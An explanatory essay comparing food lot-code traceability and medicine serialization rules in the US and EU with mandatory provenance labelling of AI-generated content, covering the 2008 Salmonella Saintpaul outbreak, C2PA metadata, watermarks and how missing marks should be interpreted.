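# What food and drug traceability systems teach about mandatory provenance for AI outputs

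## Three systems for recording where things come from

Traceability is the ability to follow a product back to its source and forward to its buyers using records. Food law requires firms to keep such records for each lot of food, and drug law also requires a unique number on every pack. In 2025 and 2026, laws in China, the European Union and California began requiring companies to mark what their AI systems generate, so that people and software can tell where an image, a recording, a video or a text came from. A record of where digital content came from and what happened to it afterwards is usually called its provenance.

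The three systems are similar up to a point. An ordinary example of each shows how they work and where they differ.

### A bag of lettuce, a pack of tablets, a picture

The FDA (2024), the US food regulator, divides the handling of fresh produce into harvesting, cooling, initial packing, shipping and receiving. Under its Food Traceability Rule, the firm that first packs a batch of lettuce gives it a lot code, a number shared by all the units packed together. The firm decides how big a lot is, though the FDA's guidance page *Traceability Lot Code* notes that smaller lots might mean less food to recall. Each later firm keeps the code unchanged in its records, and only a firm that transforms the food may replace it. A processor that chops the lettuce into bagged salad replaces the code, but the salad stays under the rule because the rule also covers mixed foods in which a listed ingredient is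 still in its listed form.

Firms can pass the code along on an invoice or in an email and don't have to print it on the bag, so the shopper may never see it. Investigators need it after customers fall ill. They look up which lots the shop received and where each lot got its code, then go directly to that place instead of working back through every wholesaler in between. In past outbreaks from romaine lettuce, it often took weeks to narrow down the possible sources, according to the National Law Review, a legal news site. The harm at issue is the illness that spreads in those weeks and the recalls of good food because nobody yet knows which food is bad.

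Medicines are tracked more closely. In the EU, the manufacturer of a prescription medicine prints a two-dimensional bar code containing a unique number on each pack, a practice called serialization. The manufacturer also seals the box so that tampering shows, and uploads the number to a central repository run, according to EUbusiness, by an industry-founded non-profit. Wholesalers scan some packs along the way. The pharmacist scans every pack when dispensing it, and the system checks the number, then marks it as used so that the same number cannot pass again. This last step is called decommissioning.

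A document published by the Oireachtas (2022), Ireland's parliament, puts the volume of scanning at about 2.5 billion checks and decommissionings a quarter across 29 countries, or some 27 million a day. The scanning has a narrow purpose, which the European Commission's *Trends in the falsification of medicinal products* (2024) describes as keeping falsified medicines out of the legal supply chain. A falsified medicine misrepresents its identity, source or history. The Commission's example is a colon-cancer drug that was stolen from hospitals, manipulated and put back on the legal market under false credentials, after which wholesalers distributed it.

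Suppose someone asks ChatGPT for a picture of a flooded street. OpenAI, which runs ChatGPT, puts two marks on the file, as its *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) describes. The first is signed metadata, information attached to the file under a digital signature that breaks if the picture or the information is later changed. The format, which users see as Content Credentials, comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry body. The second mark is a watermark, a signal hidden in the picture itself that a matching detector can read. OpenAI uses Google's watermark, SynthID.

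Some companies also use fingerprints. *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft study (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), defines a fingerprint as an identifier that software computes from the content and stores in a database. Fingerprinting adds nothing to the file, and someone who later finds a copy can match it to the stored entry.

Who checks the picture depends on where it goes. TikTok reads the signed metadata when a user uploads a file and automatically adds an "AI-generated" label, according to *Frequently Asked Questions on C2PA Content Credentials* (2026) from IPTC, a standards body for the news industry. A viewer can also upload the file to OpenAI's public checking page, which looks only for OpenAI's marks. Often nobody checks. The concern is that people will mistake a synthetic picture for a photograph and act on it. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff,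 Ricker and colleagues, 2025) describes a generated image of an explosion near the Pentagon that caused a dip in the stock market.

### Tracing, proving, warning

"Traceability" and "provenance" get used for all of this, and the loose usage hides three separate jobs.

Tracing begins when somebody knows that an item is bad and wants to find out where it came from and where the rest of the lot went. Contaminated lettuce grown by an honest farm and sold by an honest shop is still genuine, so it would pass a test of authenticity. A number shared by the whole lot is enough for tracing, because whatever contaminated one bag may well have reached the others.

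Proving that an item is genuine happens before anyone has cause for alarm, and it is done one item at a time. The pharmacist wants to know whether this pack came from the manufacturer named on it. A shared number would be nearly useless, since a counterfeiter could copy it from one real pack onto ten thousand boxes. This is why each pack has its own number and why those numbers are decommissioned. The proof also has limits, because a pack will still scan as genuine if the factory got the dose wrong.

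A warning that an item is synthetic indicates only that an AI system made it. The picture of the flooded street would carry the same marks whether it illustrated a true report or a hoax. The C2PA (2025) is explicit that Content Credentials involve no judgement on whether the recorded history is true. They let a reader confirm that the record is intact and comes from a signer on a known list. The warning is also of little use for tracing an item the way lettuce is traced. OpenAI states that its checking tool does not identify who created a piece of content or why, so a successful check leads back only to the company's tools.

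The same technology can do more than one of these jobs. Camera makers and news organisations use the same C2PA standard as OpenAI. Signed metadata helps to prove that a press photograph came from a particular camera or newsroom, while on a ChatGPT image it serves as a warning that AI made the picture. The people who handle the two files have very different reasons to care whether the metadata stays on, and most of the comparison between medicines and AI output depends on those reasons.

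### What a missing mark is worth

A drug's serial number is an authenticity mark. It identifies the drug as genuine, and whoever holds the drug wants to keep the number. The typical attack on an authenticity mark is forging, which means putting a valid-looking mark on an item that should not have one. An AI label is usually a warning mark. It identifies the item as synthetic, and anyone who hopes to pass the item off as real wants to remove the label. This removal, called stripping, is the typical attack on warning marks, but it also happens by accident when software processes a file.

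The word "watermark" obscures a difference in motive between people who use AI outputs and people who spend banknotes. The Regulatory Review's *To Prompt a Butterfly. On the Traceability of AI-Generated Creations* compares AI watermarks to those in banknotes, a technique that dates back to the paper mills of thirteenth-century Fabriano, Italy. The comparison is technically fair, since both kinds of mark are embedded in the thing they mark. But someone spending a real banknote wants its watermark intact, while someone using an AI output may want to remove it.

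Someone who wants to discredit a real photograph can try to make it look AI-generated by forging a warning mark, which Young and colleagues class as a reversal attack. But a typical deceiver wants to pass off a fake as real, and so gains by removing the mark.

The two kinds of mark therefore differ in what a viewer can infer from their absence. The strength of a missing mark as evidence that an item is fake is the share of fake items that lack the mark divided by the share of real items that lack it. A ratio well above 1 is a reason for suspicion, while a ratio of 1 means that the missing mark carries no information.

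To use invented numbers for medicines, if 90% of fake packs have no valid serial number, and one genuine pack in a thousand lacks one because of a printing or database error, then a fake pack is 900 times as likely as a genuine one to lack a valid number (0.9 divided by 0.001). A missing number is strong evidence that a pack is fake because nearly every genuine pack has one.

For a warning mark such as an AI label, the real items are photographs, which should never carry the label. The bottom of the ratio, the share of real photographs without a label, is therefore 1. The top is the share of synthetic images without a label when they reach a viewer. If half still carry theirs, the ratio is 0.5, and it cannot rise above 1 however good the labelling gets. A missing AI label is therefore never a reason for suspicion. At most it can reassure viewers, but not about deceptive images, where they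 most need reassurance, because a deceiver who strips every mark brings the ratio for those images back to 1.

When OpenAI's tool finds neither metadata nor a watermark, it draws no definite conclusion about whether the image came from OpenAI. Viewers are more willing to read something into a missing label. Höltervennhoff and colleagues had 1,354 people judge news posts that combined true or false claims with AI-generated or human-made images. When the AI images were labelled, participants believed the false claims beside them less, as lawmakers hope, but became more likely to believe false claims beside human-made images. Psychologists had already found something similar with fact-check warnings and called it the implied truth effect, in which people assume that items without a warning have passed a check. The human-made images were correctly left unlabelled, but the claims beside them were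 still false. Participants also grew more hesitant about true claims beside labelled AI images, so they treated the label partly as a judgment on the claim, although it only shows how the image was made.

A missing mark could become stronger evidence that a picture is fake if real photographs carried authenticity marks, but that is a long way off. Suppose that no fake carries a valid camera signature. If one real photograph in twenty carries one, a missing signature multiplies the odds that a picture is fake by 1/0.95, or about 1.05, which is almost no change. If nineteen in twenty carry one, it multiplies the odds by 20. Almost all of the increase comes once unsigned real photographs are rare.

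IPTC hopes that a lack of C2PA metadata will one day be enough to suggest that content might not be trustworthy. Young and colleagues expect attention to shift from synthetic content to validating what is real. Katz (2026), in *AI Content Must Now Carry a Label. Cameras Are Next*, expects pictures without a record to stand out as camera makers adopt the standard. Katz works for a company that sells provenance tools, so some optimism is natural, but he acknowledges that a missing record now "proves little by itself", because many cameras do not write one and platforms routinely strip it. Apple, whose phones take a very large share of the world's photographs, had not committed to the standard as of August 2026.

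### Goods and files

Three further differences separate lettuce and tablets from digital content.

Copying a digital file costs nothing and most copies are legitimate, whereas two packs of tablets with the same serial number mean that something has gone wrong. People share pictures, and a news website may produce several versions of one photograph to fit different screens, each a slightly different file. Many tools that handle these files also remove metadata for ordinary reasons, which is why IPTC describes C2PA metadata as "removable by design".

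Content also has no fixed supply chain. Lettuce passes from farm to packer to distributor to shop, and each firm knows whom it bought from. Drug law can narrow the path further. In the United States, firms in the chain may deal only with authorized trading partners, which hold a licence or registration. A picture might go from a chat window to a phone, a family group chat, a stranger's editing program and then a social network, and the people along the way need not know one another or keep any record. IPTC points out that publishers have no control over a file once it has left their systems. Content also changes as it travels. Young and colleagues expect more and more of it to be a mixture of real and synthetic material that keeps shifting as people edit it, whereas altering a tablet between factory and pharmacy is a matter for the authorities.

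The last difference is that anyone with a computer can produce content. A counterfeiter of medicines needs at least ingredients, packaging and a way to reach buyers. Someone who wants a synthetic picture can use an open-weight generator, a model whose parameters (the numbers that determine how it behaves) anyone can download, run and change. The company that trained the model may not know that the picture exists. In OECD data from April 2025, open-weight models made up more than half of all commercially available foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which developers build applications. That count covers all kinds of models, so it does not give the share for image generators. Young and colleagues expect a growing amount of content to come from local devices with no connection to any company's servers.

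## How food is traced from farm to shop

Food law relies on businesses generally knowing whom they buy from. Article 18 of the EU's general food law, Regulation 178/2002, requires every food business to be able to name whoever supplied it with a food or an ingredient, and the other businesses it supplied. It must give these names to the authorities on demand. A shop need not know which shopper bought what.

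### One step back, one step forward

Each food business must record who supplied it and which businesses it supplied. Guidance from the European Commission (2016) calls this "one step back" and "one step forward". No one has to keep a record of the whole route. Suppose a shop buys peppers from a wholesaler, who buys from an importer, who buys from a packer. An investigator who starts at the shop learns only the wholesaler's name. The wholesaler then names the importer, the importer names the packer, and the investigator puts the full route together from their answers.

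The arrangement is cheap, since no government has to build a database of every food sale and no firm has to show its customers where it buys. But the investigator has to make an enquiry at every link, one after another, and a single firm with bad records can stop the trace.

Article 18 does not specify what records must contain, so fairly poor records can still be legal. The Commission's guidance asks for at least names, addresses, products and dates, and treats a batch number as helpful but not compulsory. It also warns firms against relying on invoices, because in past food crises these showed who had bought the food but not where it had gone, for example into storage. The duty to trace food ends at the EU's border, so an importer must know which foreign firm exported the food, but that firm has no such duty.

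The largest gap is inside the firm. Apart from special rules for some sectors, a business does not have to link the batches that came in with the batches that went out. If the wholesaler buys peppers from five importers and cannot tell which of them supplied the shop's boxes, the investigator has five trails to follow. If each importer buys from four packers and keeps equally loose records, there are 20. The Commission leaves each firm to decide whether to link incoming and outgoing batches, but points out that doing so would make withdrawals narrower and probably save the firm money.

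### Tomatoes, then peppers

The FDA issued a similar rule in 2004, with exemptions for farms and restaurants. In 2008 it had to work with the resulting records during the largest American outbreak of food-borne disease in a decade.

On May 22, 2008, New Mexico's health department told the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) about four people infected with the same strain of an uncommon bacterium, *Salmonella* Saintpaul. The outbreak spread to 43 states, the District of Columbia and Canada, according to the CDC's *Outbreak of Salmonella Serotype Saintpaul Infections Associated with Multiple Raw Produce Items* (2008). *2008 outbreak of Salmonella Saintpaul infections associated with raw produce* (2011), published in the New England Journal of Medicine, reported 1,500 cases. About a fifth of those patients went to hospital, and two died.

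The first study compared 51 patients with 106 healthy people. The odds of having eaten raw tomatoes were 5.6 times as high among the patients. The researchers did not ask about jalapeño or serrano peppers, because only five of the first 19 patients they interviewed remembered eating any peppers other than bell peppers. On June 7 the FDA warned people nationwide not to eat certain kinds of raw tomatoes.

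Inspectors then tried to find where the tomatoes had come from. Acheson (2008), the FDA's associate commissioner for foods, told Congress that shops often sell tomatoes loose, with no package to read, and that many of the tomatoes had passed through repacking facilities, which may have mixed them with tomatoes from other sources. He added that firms might record the same tomatoes under different names, such as "hothouse", "tomato bulk" or "green six-by-six". Stupak (2008), in *The Recent Salmonella Outbreak*, a statement to the House subcommittee that he chaired, said that most companies kept records in their own way, and that FDA staff had spent many hours trying to link one company's records to the next. The traces did not lead to a common packer, distributor or growing area. The Produce News' *Questions linger about source, FDA handling of Salmonella outbreak* reported that the FDA also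 tested about 1,700 tomato samples, and that all were negative for the outbreak strain.

In *National Outbreak of Salmonella Serotype Saintpaul Infections* (2011), Mody, Greene and colleagues describe how they found the source of the outbreak by questioning diners at restaurants in Texas about every item on the menu. At one restaurant, 45 of 47 patients had eaten the red salsa, which contained raw tomatoes and raw jalapeños, compared with 11 of 40 healthy diners. Patients had also eaten salsa at a second restaurant chain, but its cooks used canned tomatoes, so raw jalapeños were the only ingredient the two salsas could have had in common.

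Investigators used invoices and bills of lading (documents that list what a shipment contains) to trace the jalapeños to two importers in southern Texas. A pepper they collected from one importer on July 11 carried the outbreak strain. They traced that importer's peppers to a packing facility in Mexico and found the strain again in water and serrano peppers at the farm that was the facility's main pepper supplier. The FDA lifted the tomato warning on July 17, after 40 days, and nobody ever found a contaminated tomato. The Produce Safety Project's *Breakdown* (2008), a review of the public record, cites estimates that the episode cost the tomato industry more than $100 million in Florida and close to $14 million in Georgia.

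Bad records were only part of the problem. The original mistake was to suspect the wrong food, and the pepper trace succeeded with the same kind of paperwork as the failed tomato trace. Better records might still have exposed that mistake sooner. If tomatoes were the source, the traces should have met somewhere. When they didn't, either the food was wrong or the records were too poor to show the meeting point, and in June 2008 the second explanation was easy to believe. With complete records, the failure to meet would have been strong evidence against tomatoes. Mody and colleagues counted it among their reasons for suspecting another food, and the Produce Safety Project argues that federal officials should have treated it as a warning.

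Tomato growers disputed that their product was hard to trace. The news report *Farmers, lawmakers criticize salmonella response* (2008) said that in a recent test, investigators traced a tomato from a Sacramento fast-food restaurant to a Californian farm in only 35 minutes. The FDA blamed the difficulty on the many businesses that still kept records on paper, according to CIDRAP's *State models cited as ways to improve outbreak responses*. Both accounts may be right, because one tomato with a well-documented route is much easier to trace than the tomatoes eaten by many patients, when some of those tomatoes have been through a repacker.

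### What the US rule adds

In 2011 Congress ordered the FDA to require better records for risky foods. The FDA responded with *Requirements for Additional Traceability Records for Certain Foods* (2022), the Food Traceability Rule behind the lettuce example above. According to the rule, the older records left out farms and restaurants, lacked uniform content, often had no lot code, and did not link what a firm received with what it sent out.

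The new rule covers only foods on a list, which the FDA compiled by scoring foods on seven equally weighted criteria, including past outbreaks, the likelihood of contamination, how much people eat and the cost of the resulting illness. The list includes fresh tomatoes and peppers, leafy greens, melons, sprouts, soft cheeses, eggs in their shells, nut butters, most fish and shellfish, and refrigerated deli salads, but not hard cheese. Food that gets a "kill step", a treatment that greatly reduces the number of pathogens, is exempt from most or all of the requirements. Some small farms, shops and restaurants are fully exempt.

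For a food on the list, the rule requires firms to make a record at certain points, which the FDA calls critical tracking events. These include the harvesting, cooling, packing, shipping and receiving of produce, the first receipt on land of fish from a boat, and any transformation of the food, such as cutting, mixing or repacking it. The facts that a firm must record at each event are called key data elements. For a shipment of tomatoes, they include the lot code, the places and date involved, and a description of the product with its variety and the size and style of its packaging.

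Along with the lot code, the shipper must send the buyer information about the place that assigned it. Many firms objected that this would reveal their suppliers to their customers, so the FDA lets them send a reference instead, such as a web address that opens only for someone with a government email account. The buyer cannot follow the reference, but an investigator can use it to go straight to the packer.

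A firm that transforms food, and so replaces its lot code, must record which lots went into the new product. EU law does not require this link between a firm's inputs and outputs. Growers must also keep a map with the coordinates of each field, so that food can be traced to the field where it was grown.

There is still no central database. The FDA has to ask each firm for its records, and the firm has 24 hours to produce them. During an outbreak or a recall, the agency can ask for a sortable spreadsheet covering particular dates or lot codes, although smaller firms may send the information in another form.

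### Five patients and three outlets

A hypothetical outbreak shows how the codes work together. Five people fall ill with the same strain of *Salmonella*, and interviews point to cucumbers they bought or ate at three places. Investigators ask each place which lots it had on sale in the days before the patients fell ill, and look up who packed those lots.

| Outlet | Patients | Lots on sale, with the farm that packed them |
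|---|---|---|
| Supermarket | 2 | H-31 (Hill Farm), R-12 (River Farm), S-07 (South Farm) |
| Restaurant | 1 | R-12 (River Farm), E-55 (East Farm), W-20 (West Farm) |
| Corner shop | 2 | N-02 (North Farm), L-44 (Lake Farm), R-13 (River Farm) |

No single lot reached all three outlets, but River Farm supplied all of them. This could be a coincidence, though that becomes less likely as the number of outlets grows. If 40 farms of equal size supply the region and each outlet buys from three of them at random, two outlets will share a farm about one time in five, and three outlets will all share one less than one time in 50. Inspectors would therefore go to River Farm and take samples. A shared supplier is weaker evidence when it is very large, because a farm that supplies half the region will appear in many shops' records whether or not its cucumbers are contaminated.

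They also need to find the rest of the food. River Farm's shipping records list the wholesalers that bought lots R-12 and R-13, and the wholesalers' records list the shops. They still have to trace forward one link at a time, because the lot code leads directly only to the place that assigned it. If each lot contained 500 boxes, the recall covers 1,000 boxes.

Now suppose the corner shop has no lot codes, and its wholesaler cannot say which of the 20 lots it handled that week, including R-13, went there. The investigators have only two outlets that share a farm, which happens one time in five by chance. They can wait for more people to fall ill, or warn the public about all 10,000 boxes the wholesaler handled. If they recall only R-12, shoppers will keep buying R-13.

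Mixing lots makes more food suspect even when the records are good. Suppose a repacker mixes R-12 with four other lots of the same size and repacks the cucumbers under a new code. All 2,500 boxes are now suspect, because any of them may hold a cucumber from River Farm or one that touched it. The new code identifies only the repacker, so investigators need the repacker's list of the five original lots to trace the cucumbers any further back.

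A firm's careful records are less useful to it if the firms it trades with keep poor ones. FDA (2025) gave this as a reason for proposing to postpone the rule's deadline from January 2026 to July 2028. Even the few firms that were nearly ready depended on accurate data from trading partners that might not be ready.

### A packet of mangoes

A well-known trial by Walmart, the American retailer, and IBM, the technology company, cut the time needed to trace sliced mangoes to their origin from almost seven days to 2.2 seconds. LF Decentralized Trust's *How Walmart brought unprecedented transparency to the food supply chain* (2019) reports that Frank Yiannas, then Walmart's head of food safety, bought a packet at a nearby store and asked staff to find the farm, which they did by phoning and emailing suppliers. Walmart and IBM then built a shared record on a blockchain, a database that several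 parties keep jointly and in which nobody can alter an old entry without the others noticing. Suppliers labelled their goods and uploaded their own data.

The seven days were spent gathering information from firms that held it separately, while the 2.2 seconds were spent looking up information that suppliers had already gathered and entered. The comparison leaves out the time suppliers took to enter it. The fields were ordinary. *Food Traceability on Blockchain* (Kamath, 2018) lists the lot number, pack date, quantity, order number and shipment identifiers as mandatory. A conventional database with the same entries would presumably answer about as fast. Yiannas argued for a blockchain on the grounds that Walmart's earlier, centralized systems had never spread widely enough. That argument is about persuading firms to take part and has little to do with speed.

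Walmart's trial shows that a trace can be almost instant once every firm along the route has entered its data in a common format. The tomato growers' 35-minute trace in 2008 had already suggested something similar without a blockchain. Walmart did not test whether the entries were true. A blockchain can show that nobody has changed an entry since a supplier made it, but if the supplier entered the wrong farm, the error becomes part of the permanent record. The trial also did not involve an actual outbreak, in which several patients may only partly remember what they ate and a supplier or two may never have joined the system. Both accounts of the trial come from interested parties. LF Decentralized Trust promotes the software that Walmart used, and IBM is a paying member of the institute that funded Kamath's study.

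### Costs and benefits

The FDA estimates that its rule will cut tracing time by 83%. It applied that figure to past outbreaks of four pathogens to estimate how much illness faster tracing would prevent, then added the savings from narrower recalls and public warnings. The annual figures below use a discount rate of 7%.

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less illness | $59 million | $780 million | $2.2 billion |
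| Narrower recalls and warnings | $233 million | $575 million | $1.8 billion |
| Costs | $63 million | $570 million | $2.3 billion |

On the central estimates, the rule's benefits are about 2.4 times its costs, and the savings from narrower recalls would cover those costs on their own. But the ranges are wide enough to include a large loss. At the lowest estimate of benefits and the highest estimate of costs, the rule would return about 13 cents for each dollar spent.

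The 83% cut in tracing time is a forecast, because no one has yet been able to compare outbreaks before and after the rule. It also applies to only one stage of an investigation. In the Saintpaul outbreak, a median of 17 days passed between a patient falling ill and a laboratory submitting the strain's genetic fingerprint to the national database. Cutting a three-week trace by 83% would also save about 17 days, but only after the laboratories and interviewers had done their work. By the Produce Safety Project's count, about 55% of the patients were already ill on the day of the national tomato warning, so no improvement in tracing after that date could have helped them.

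Past outbreaks give some support to the idea that better information speeds up tracing. Acheson told Congress that a 2007 trace of contaminated peanut butter went quickly because patients still had the jars, which identified the manufacturer. A 2006 trace of bagged spinach took somewhat longer, but investigators used the bags to find the processor and the processor's records to find the farms. The comparison with loose tomatoes is suggestive at best, because in both of the easier cases patients still had the food at home and investigators were looking for the right food.

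The evidence on recalls is a little better. According to Kamath, officials took almost two weeks to trace the spinach to one supplier, one day's production and one lot number, and in the meantime shops and restaurants across the country stopped selling spinach. Had officials known the lot on the first day, nearly all of that spinach could have stayed on sale. Faster tracing would have saved money mainly for growers who had done nothing wrong, as it would have for the tomato growers two years later.

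Tracing a pepper does not prevent *Salmonella* from contaminating it. The European Commission wrote in its guidance that "Traceability does not itself make food safe", and Acheson argued in 2008 that preventing contamination on farms mattered more than reacting faster to it.

### When a record is false

Lot codes work well for finding the source of an illness and the rest of the affected food, provided that the firms are honest and reasonably careful. They offer much less protection against a firm that lies. A dishonest wholesaler could copy a real code onto the invoice for another farm's cucumbers without being detected at the time, because nobody checks the code when a shopper buys the food.

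The one safeguard is that both the sender and the receiver record each shipment, so an invented delivery from River Farm would be missing from River Farm's own books. But investigators usually compare the two sets of records only after something has gone wrong, and the comparison fails if both firms took part in the fraud. It also fails if the goods were already mislabelled when the first honest firm bought them, as with some of the horsemeat that Europeans ate as beef in 2013. The records can then match at every later step.

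The FDA lists possible deterrence of fraud among the rule's benefits but does not quantify it. Walmart's second trial, with pork in China, addressed authenticity more directly because suppliers uploaded certificates for their meat. Buyers could see a certificate immediately, but they still had to trust its issuer and trust that it described the meat in the packet.

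## How medicine packs are numbered and checked

Each medicine pack should have its own serial number, whereas many packs share a lot code. Two packs with the same serial number are therefore a sign that something is wrong, but only someone who can see both copies will notice. Packs in the United States and the EU carry nearly the same information, but the two systems use it quite differently, and the difference matters most when a counterfeiter copies a real serial number.

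### What the bar code contains

The square bar code on the box is a Data Matrix, a grid of light and dark cells with enough spare information for a scanner to correct some reading errors. In both systems the code contains four main fields.

| Field | Invented example | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Product code | 09912345678904 | Identifies the medicine, its strength and the size of the pack |
| Serial number | 7K2M94XQ1T8B | Distinguishes this pack from every other pack of the same product |
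| Lot number | B4471 | Links the pack to others from the same batch, for recalls |
| Expiry date | 31 March 2028 | Shows when the pack is too old to dispense |

In the United States the product code is based on the National Drug Code, which identifies each drug product. EU countries may add a fifth field for a national reimbursement number. Two different medicines can have the same serial number, so a check always uses both the product code and the serial number. Except on very small packs, EU manufacturers also print both in ordinary characters so that a pharmacist can type them in if the bar code is damaged.

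The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2016/161* (2016), which contains the detailed EU rules, requires manufacturers to randomize serial numbers so that the chance of guessing one is below one in 10,000. If packs were numbered in sequence, anyone who bought one could guess the numbers of thousands of others. Suppose a million packs of a medicine are on the market. There are ten billion possible ten-digit numbers, so a random guess would have exactly a one in 10,000 chance of matching a real pack, which is not below the limit. With eleven digits the chance falls to one in 100,000, and the regulation allows up to 20 characters. A counterfeiter who printed 10,000 boxes with guessed eleven-digit numbers would have about a one in ten chance of matching at least one real pack, and every wrong guess that a pharmacist scanned would raise an alert.

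Copying a number from a real box is much easier than guessing one, and randomization does nothing to prevent it.

### From factory to pharmacy in the United States

Congress passed the Drug Supply Chain Security Act in 2013 and gave firms ten years to work up to tracing individual packs. The Act, which the FDA publishes as *Title II of the Drug Quality and Security Act*, covers nearly every change of ownership between the manufacturer and the pharmacy.

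A manufacturer might sell a sealed case of 48 packs to a wholesaler, who later sells six of them to a pharmacy. At each sale the seller provides transaction information and a transaction statement. The transaction information gives the product, its strength and form, the size and number of containers, the lot number, the date, and the names and addresses of the seller and the buyer. In the Act's final stage it also includes the identifier of every pack, so the pharmacy receives six serial numbers. In the transaction statement the seller declares, among other things, that it has the required licence or registration, that it bought the drug from a firm that has one too, and that it did not knowingly ship a suspect product or give false information. Wholesalers and pharmacies must refuse goods that come without these documents, and must keep the documents for six years.

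The wholesaler may not have to open the case and scan all 48 packs. The Act requires the FDA to define when a firm may infer the contents of a sealed case from the code on the outside. If the manufacturer recorded the wrong pack numbers, a wholesaler that infers the contents will have the wrong numbers too.

Until November 27, 2023, sellers also had to pass on a transaction history that listed the drug's earlier sales. That duty has ended, according to an October 2024 FDA letter that exempted firms from parts of the Act. Each firm now keeps records of its own purchases and sales, and anyone who wants the whole route has to collect them from one firm after another. This follows the "one step back, one step forward" rule of food law, except that each pack has a number as well as each lot. Officials can ask for the route during a recall or an investigation, and an authorized firm can ask for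 it when investigating a suspect pack. A firm that repackages a drug gives it a new identifier and must be able to link this to the manufacturer's original one, much as a salad processor must record which lots of lettuce went into the bag.

Since 2015, firms have been allowed to deal only with authorized trading partners. Manufacturers and repackagers must register with the FDA, while wholesalers, logistics companies and pharmacies need a licence. This rule stops some frauds that a number on a box cannot. An unlicensed seller may not sell perfect copies of a medicine pack to a pharmacy, even if they scan correctly, and the pharmacist can discover the problem by looking up the seller's licence. The rule helps much less against a licensed firm that turns dishonest.

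A pack becomes a suspect product when a firm has reason to believe it may be counterfeit, stolen, dangerously adulterated or part of a fraudulent sale. The firm must separate it from stock intended for sale and investigate with its trading partners. It checks the sales documents and can ask the manufacturer whether the identifier is genuine. The manufacturer normally has 24 hours to answer. If the pack is legitimate, it can go back on sale. If there is credible evidence that it isn't, the firm removes it from the supply chain and keeps a sample for testing where necessary. The firm also has 24 hours to notify the FDA and any trading partners that may have received the same product, and those partners must then search their own stock.

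The Act requires a pharmacy with many suspect packs to check the numbers on only three of them or 10%, whichever is more. Suppose a pharmacy has 50 suspect packs, and five of them are fakes with invented numbers. If it picks five packs at random to check, it will miss all the fakes about 58% of the time. It might still catch them by examining the documents or the packs themselves.

Nearly all of these checks happen because someone suspects a problem with a pack. The main exception is returned goods, whose numbers a manufacturer or wholesaler must verify before reselling them. The Act does not require a pharmacist to check each pack with the manufacturer before dispensing it. Dispensing to a patient does not count as a transaction, so the record ends at the pharmacy and nobody has to mark the number as used.

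### From factory to patient in the EU

The EU adopted its Falsified Medicines Directive in 2011, and the detailed rules have applied since February 9, 2019. They cover most prescription medicines and a few others at risk of falsification.

The company with official permission to sell a medicine (the marketing authorization holder) must make sure that each pack's number is in the repository before the manufacturer releases the pack for sale. The repository is a network of national databases connected through a central hub, so a pharmacist in one country can check a pack intended for another. The operators must verify each user's identity and role before letting them connect.

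Many packs then reach the pharmacy without another scan. Wholesalers do not have to check packs they buy directly from the manufacturer, from the company that holds the marketing authorization, or from a wholesaler with a contract to distribute for that company. They must check packs they buy from any other wholesaler and all packs that customers return. The European Commission chose these two cases because falsified medicines had entered the supply chain through them before.

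The pharmacist checks both the number and the seal. The number shows that the legitimate manufacturer issued it, and the seal shows whether anyone has opened the box since. Both checks are necessary because a criminal can refill a genuine box, which already has a genuine number, or print a new box and give it an unbroken seal. The EU does not specify in detail what a seal should look like or how to check it, and the European Commission acknowledged in its 2024 report that this can make seals less effective. *The impact of global falsified medicines regulation on healthcare stakeholders* (Melia, English and Naughton, 2024) points out that the US Act does not require a seal at all.

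The number passes if the repository lists the same product code and serial number as active. The pharmacist then decommissions the number, usually as part of the same scan. To avoid delaying customers, the repository must answer at least 95% of queries in less than 300 milliseconds, not counting the internet connection. If the check suggests that the pack may not be authentic, the pharmacist must keep it and inform the authorities.

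The rules allow for the different ways medicines leave the supply chain. Hospitals may decommission packs on arrival instead of when a patient needs them. A pharmacist who sells part of a pack decommissions the pack when opening it. Wholesalers decommission packs that they export from the EU or send for destruction, and countries may require them to do the same for packs going to dentists, prisons or schools. If the connection fails, a pharmacist may record the number, dispense the medicine and check the number later, by which time the patient may already have taken the medicine.

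Pharmacists can also reverse a decommissioning, for example after scanning a pack that the customer decides not to take. They must do so within ten days and at the same premises, and the pack must not have gone to a patient. Without these limits, a counterfeiter with access to the system could reactivate the same number repeatedly. A dishonest pharmacist could still try this by lying about whether the pack had left the shop, but the repository logs every operation and who performed it.

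### One number on 100 fakes

Suppose a counterfeiter copies the bar code of one genuine pack onto 100 fakes, and all 101 packs reach EU pharmacies. The first pack a pharmacist scans will pass because the number is still active. That scan decommissions the number. The repository confirms only active numbers, so the other 100 packs will fail, even at other pharmacies.

If a counterfeiter copies the number of a genuine, undispensed pack onto 100 fakes, only the first of the 101 packs to be scanned at the counter will pass. If the packs arrive in random order, the genuine one has only a 1 in 101 chance of being first. One patient will therefore probably receive a fake that passed the check, and the genuine pack will later raise an alert. The pharmacist can tell from an alert that something is wrong with the number, but not which pack is genuine. If the counterfeiter copied the number from a pack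 that a patient had already collected, all 100 fakes would fail.

A counterfeiter would do better to copy 100 different numbers from 100 genuine packs that are still for sale, and put each on one fake. A fake passes the check if it reaches a pharmacist before the genuine pack with the same number, and about 50 will. But the counterfeiter needs access to 100 unsold packs, and the later pack in each pair will still raise an alert, so investigators would soon have 100 alerts.

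Decommissioning does not protect anyone earlier in the chain. When a wholesaler checks a pack and sells it on within the EU, the number normally stays active. The wholesaler could scan 100 fakes carrying the same active number and each would pass, although the repository's log would record 100 scans of that number.

The limit of one pack also assumes that pharmacists scan everything. In September 2023, according to the European Commission, they failed to decommission 26% of the packs they dispensed. If the same share of the 100 fakes went unscanned, 26 would reach patients without any check and one of the others might pass, so about 27 would get through. *EMVO and EMVS Update*, a presentation by Queirós on the EU system, puts the share of packs decommissioned in December 2025 at 90%. At that rate, about 11 of the fakes would get through. The number could be higher if the counterfeiter knew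 which pharmacies or hospitals tended not to scan. Pharmacists also have to act on alerts, but in March 2024 six EU countries still let them dispense packs that had raised one, because so many alerts were false.

The same 101 packs would be harder to detect in the United States. Suppose a licensed wholesaler buys the genuine pack, makes the 100 copies and sells one pack to each of 101 pharmacies. Each pharmacy receives a complete set of documents from an authorized trading partner, with a serial number that matches the one on the box. If a pharmacist asks the manufacturer about the number, the manufacturer can truthfully confirm issuing it. None of the pharmacies decommissions the number, so after one pack is sold, the other 100 still pass the same checks.

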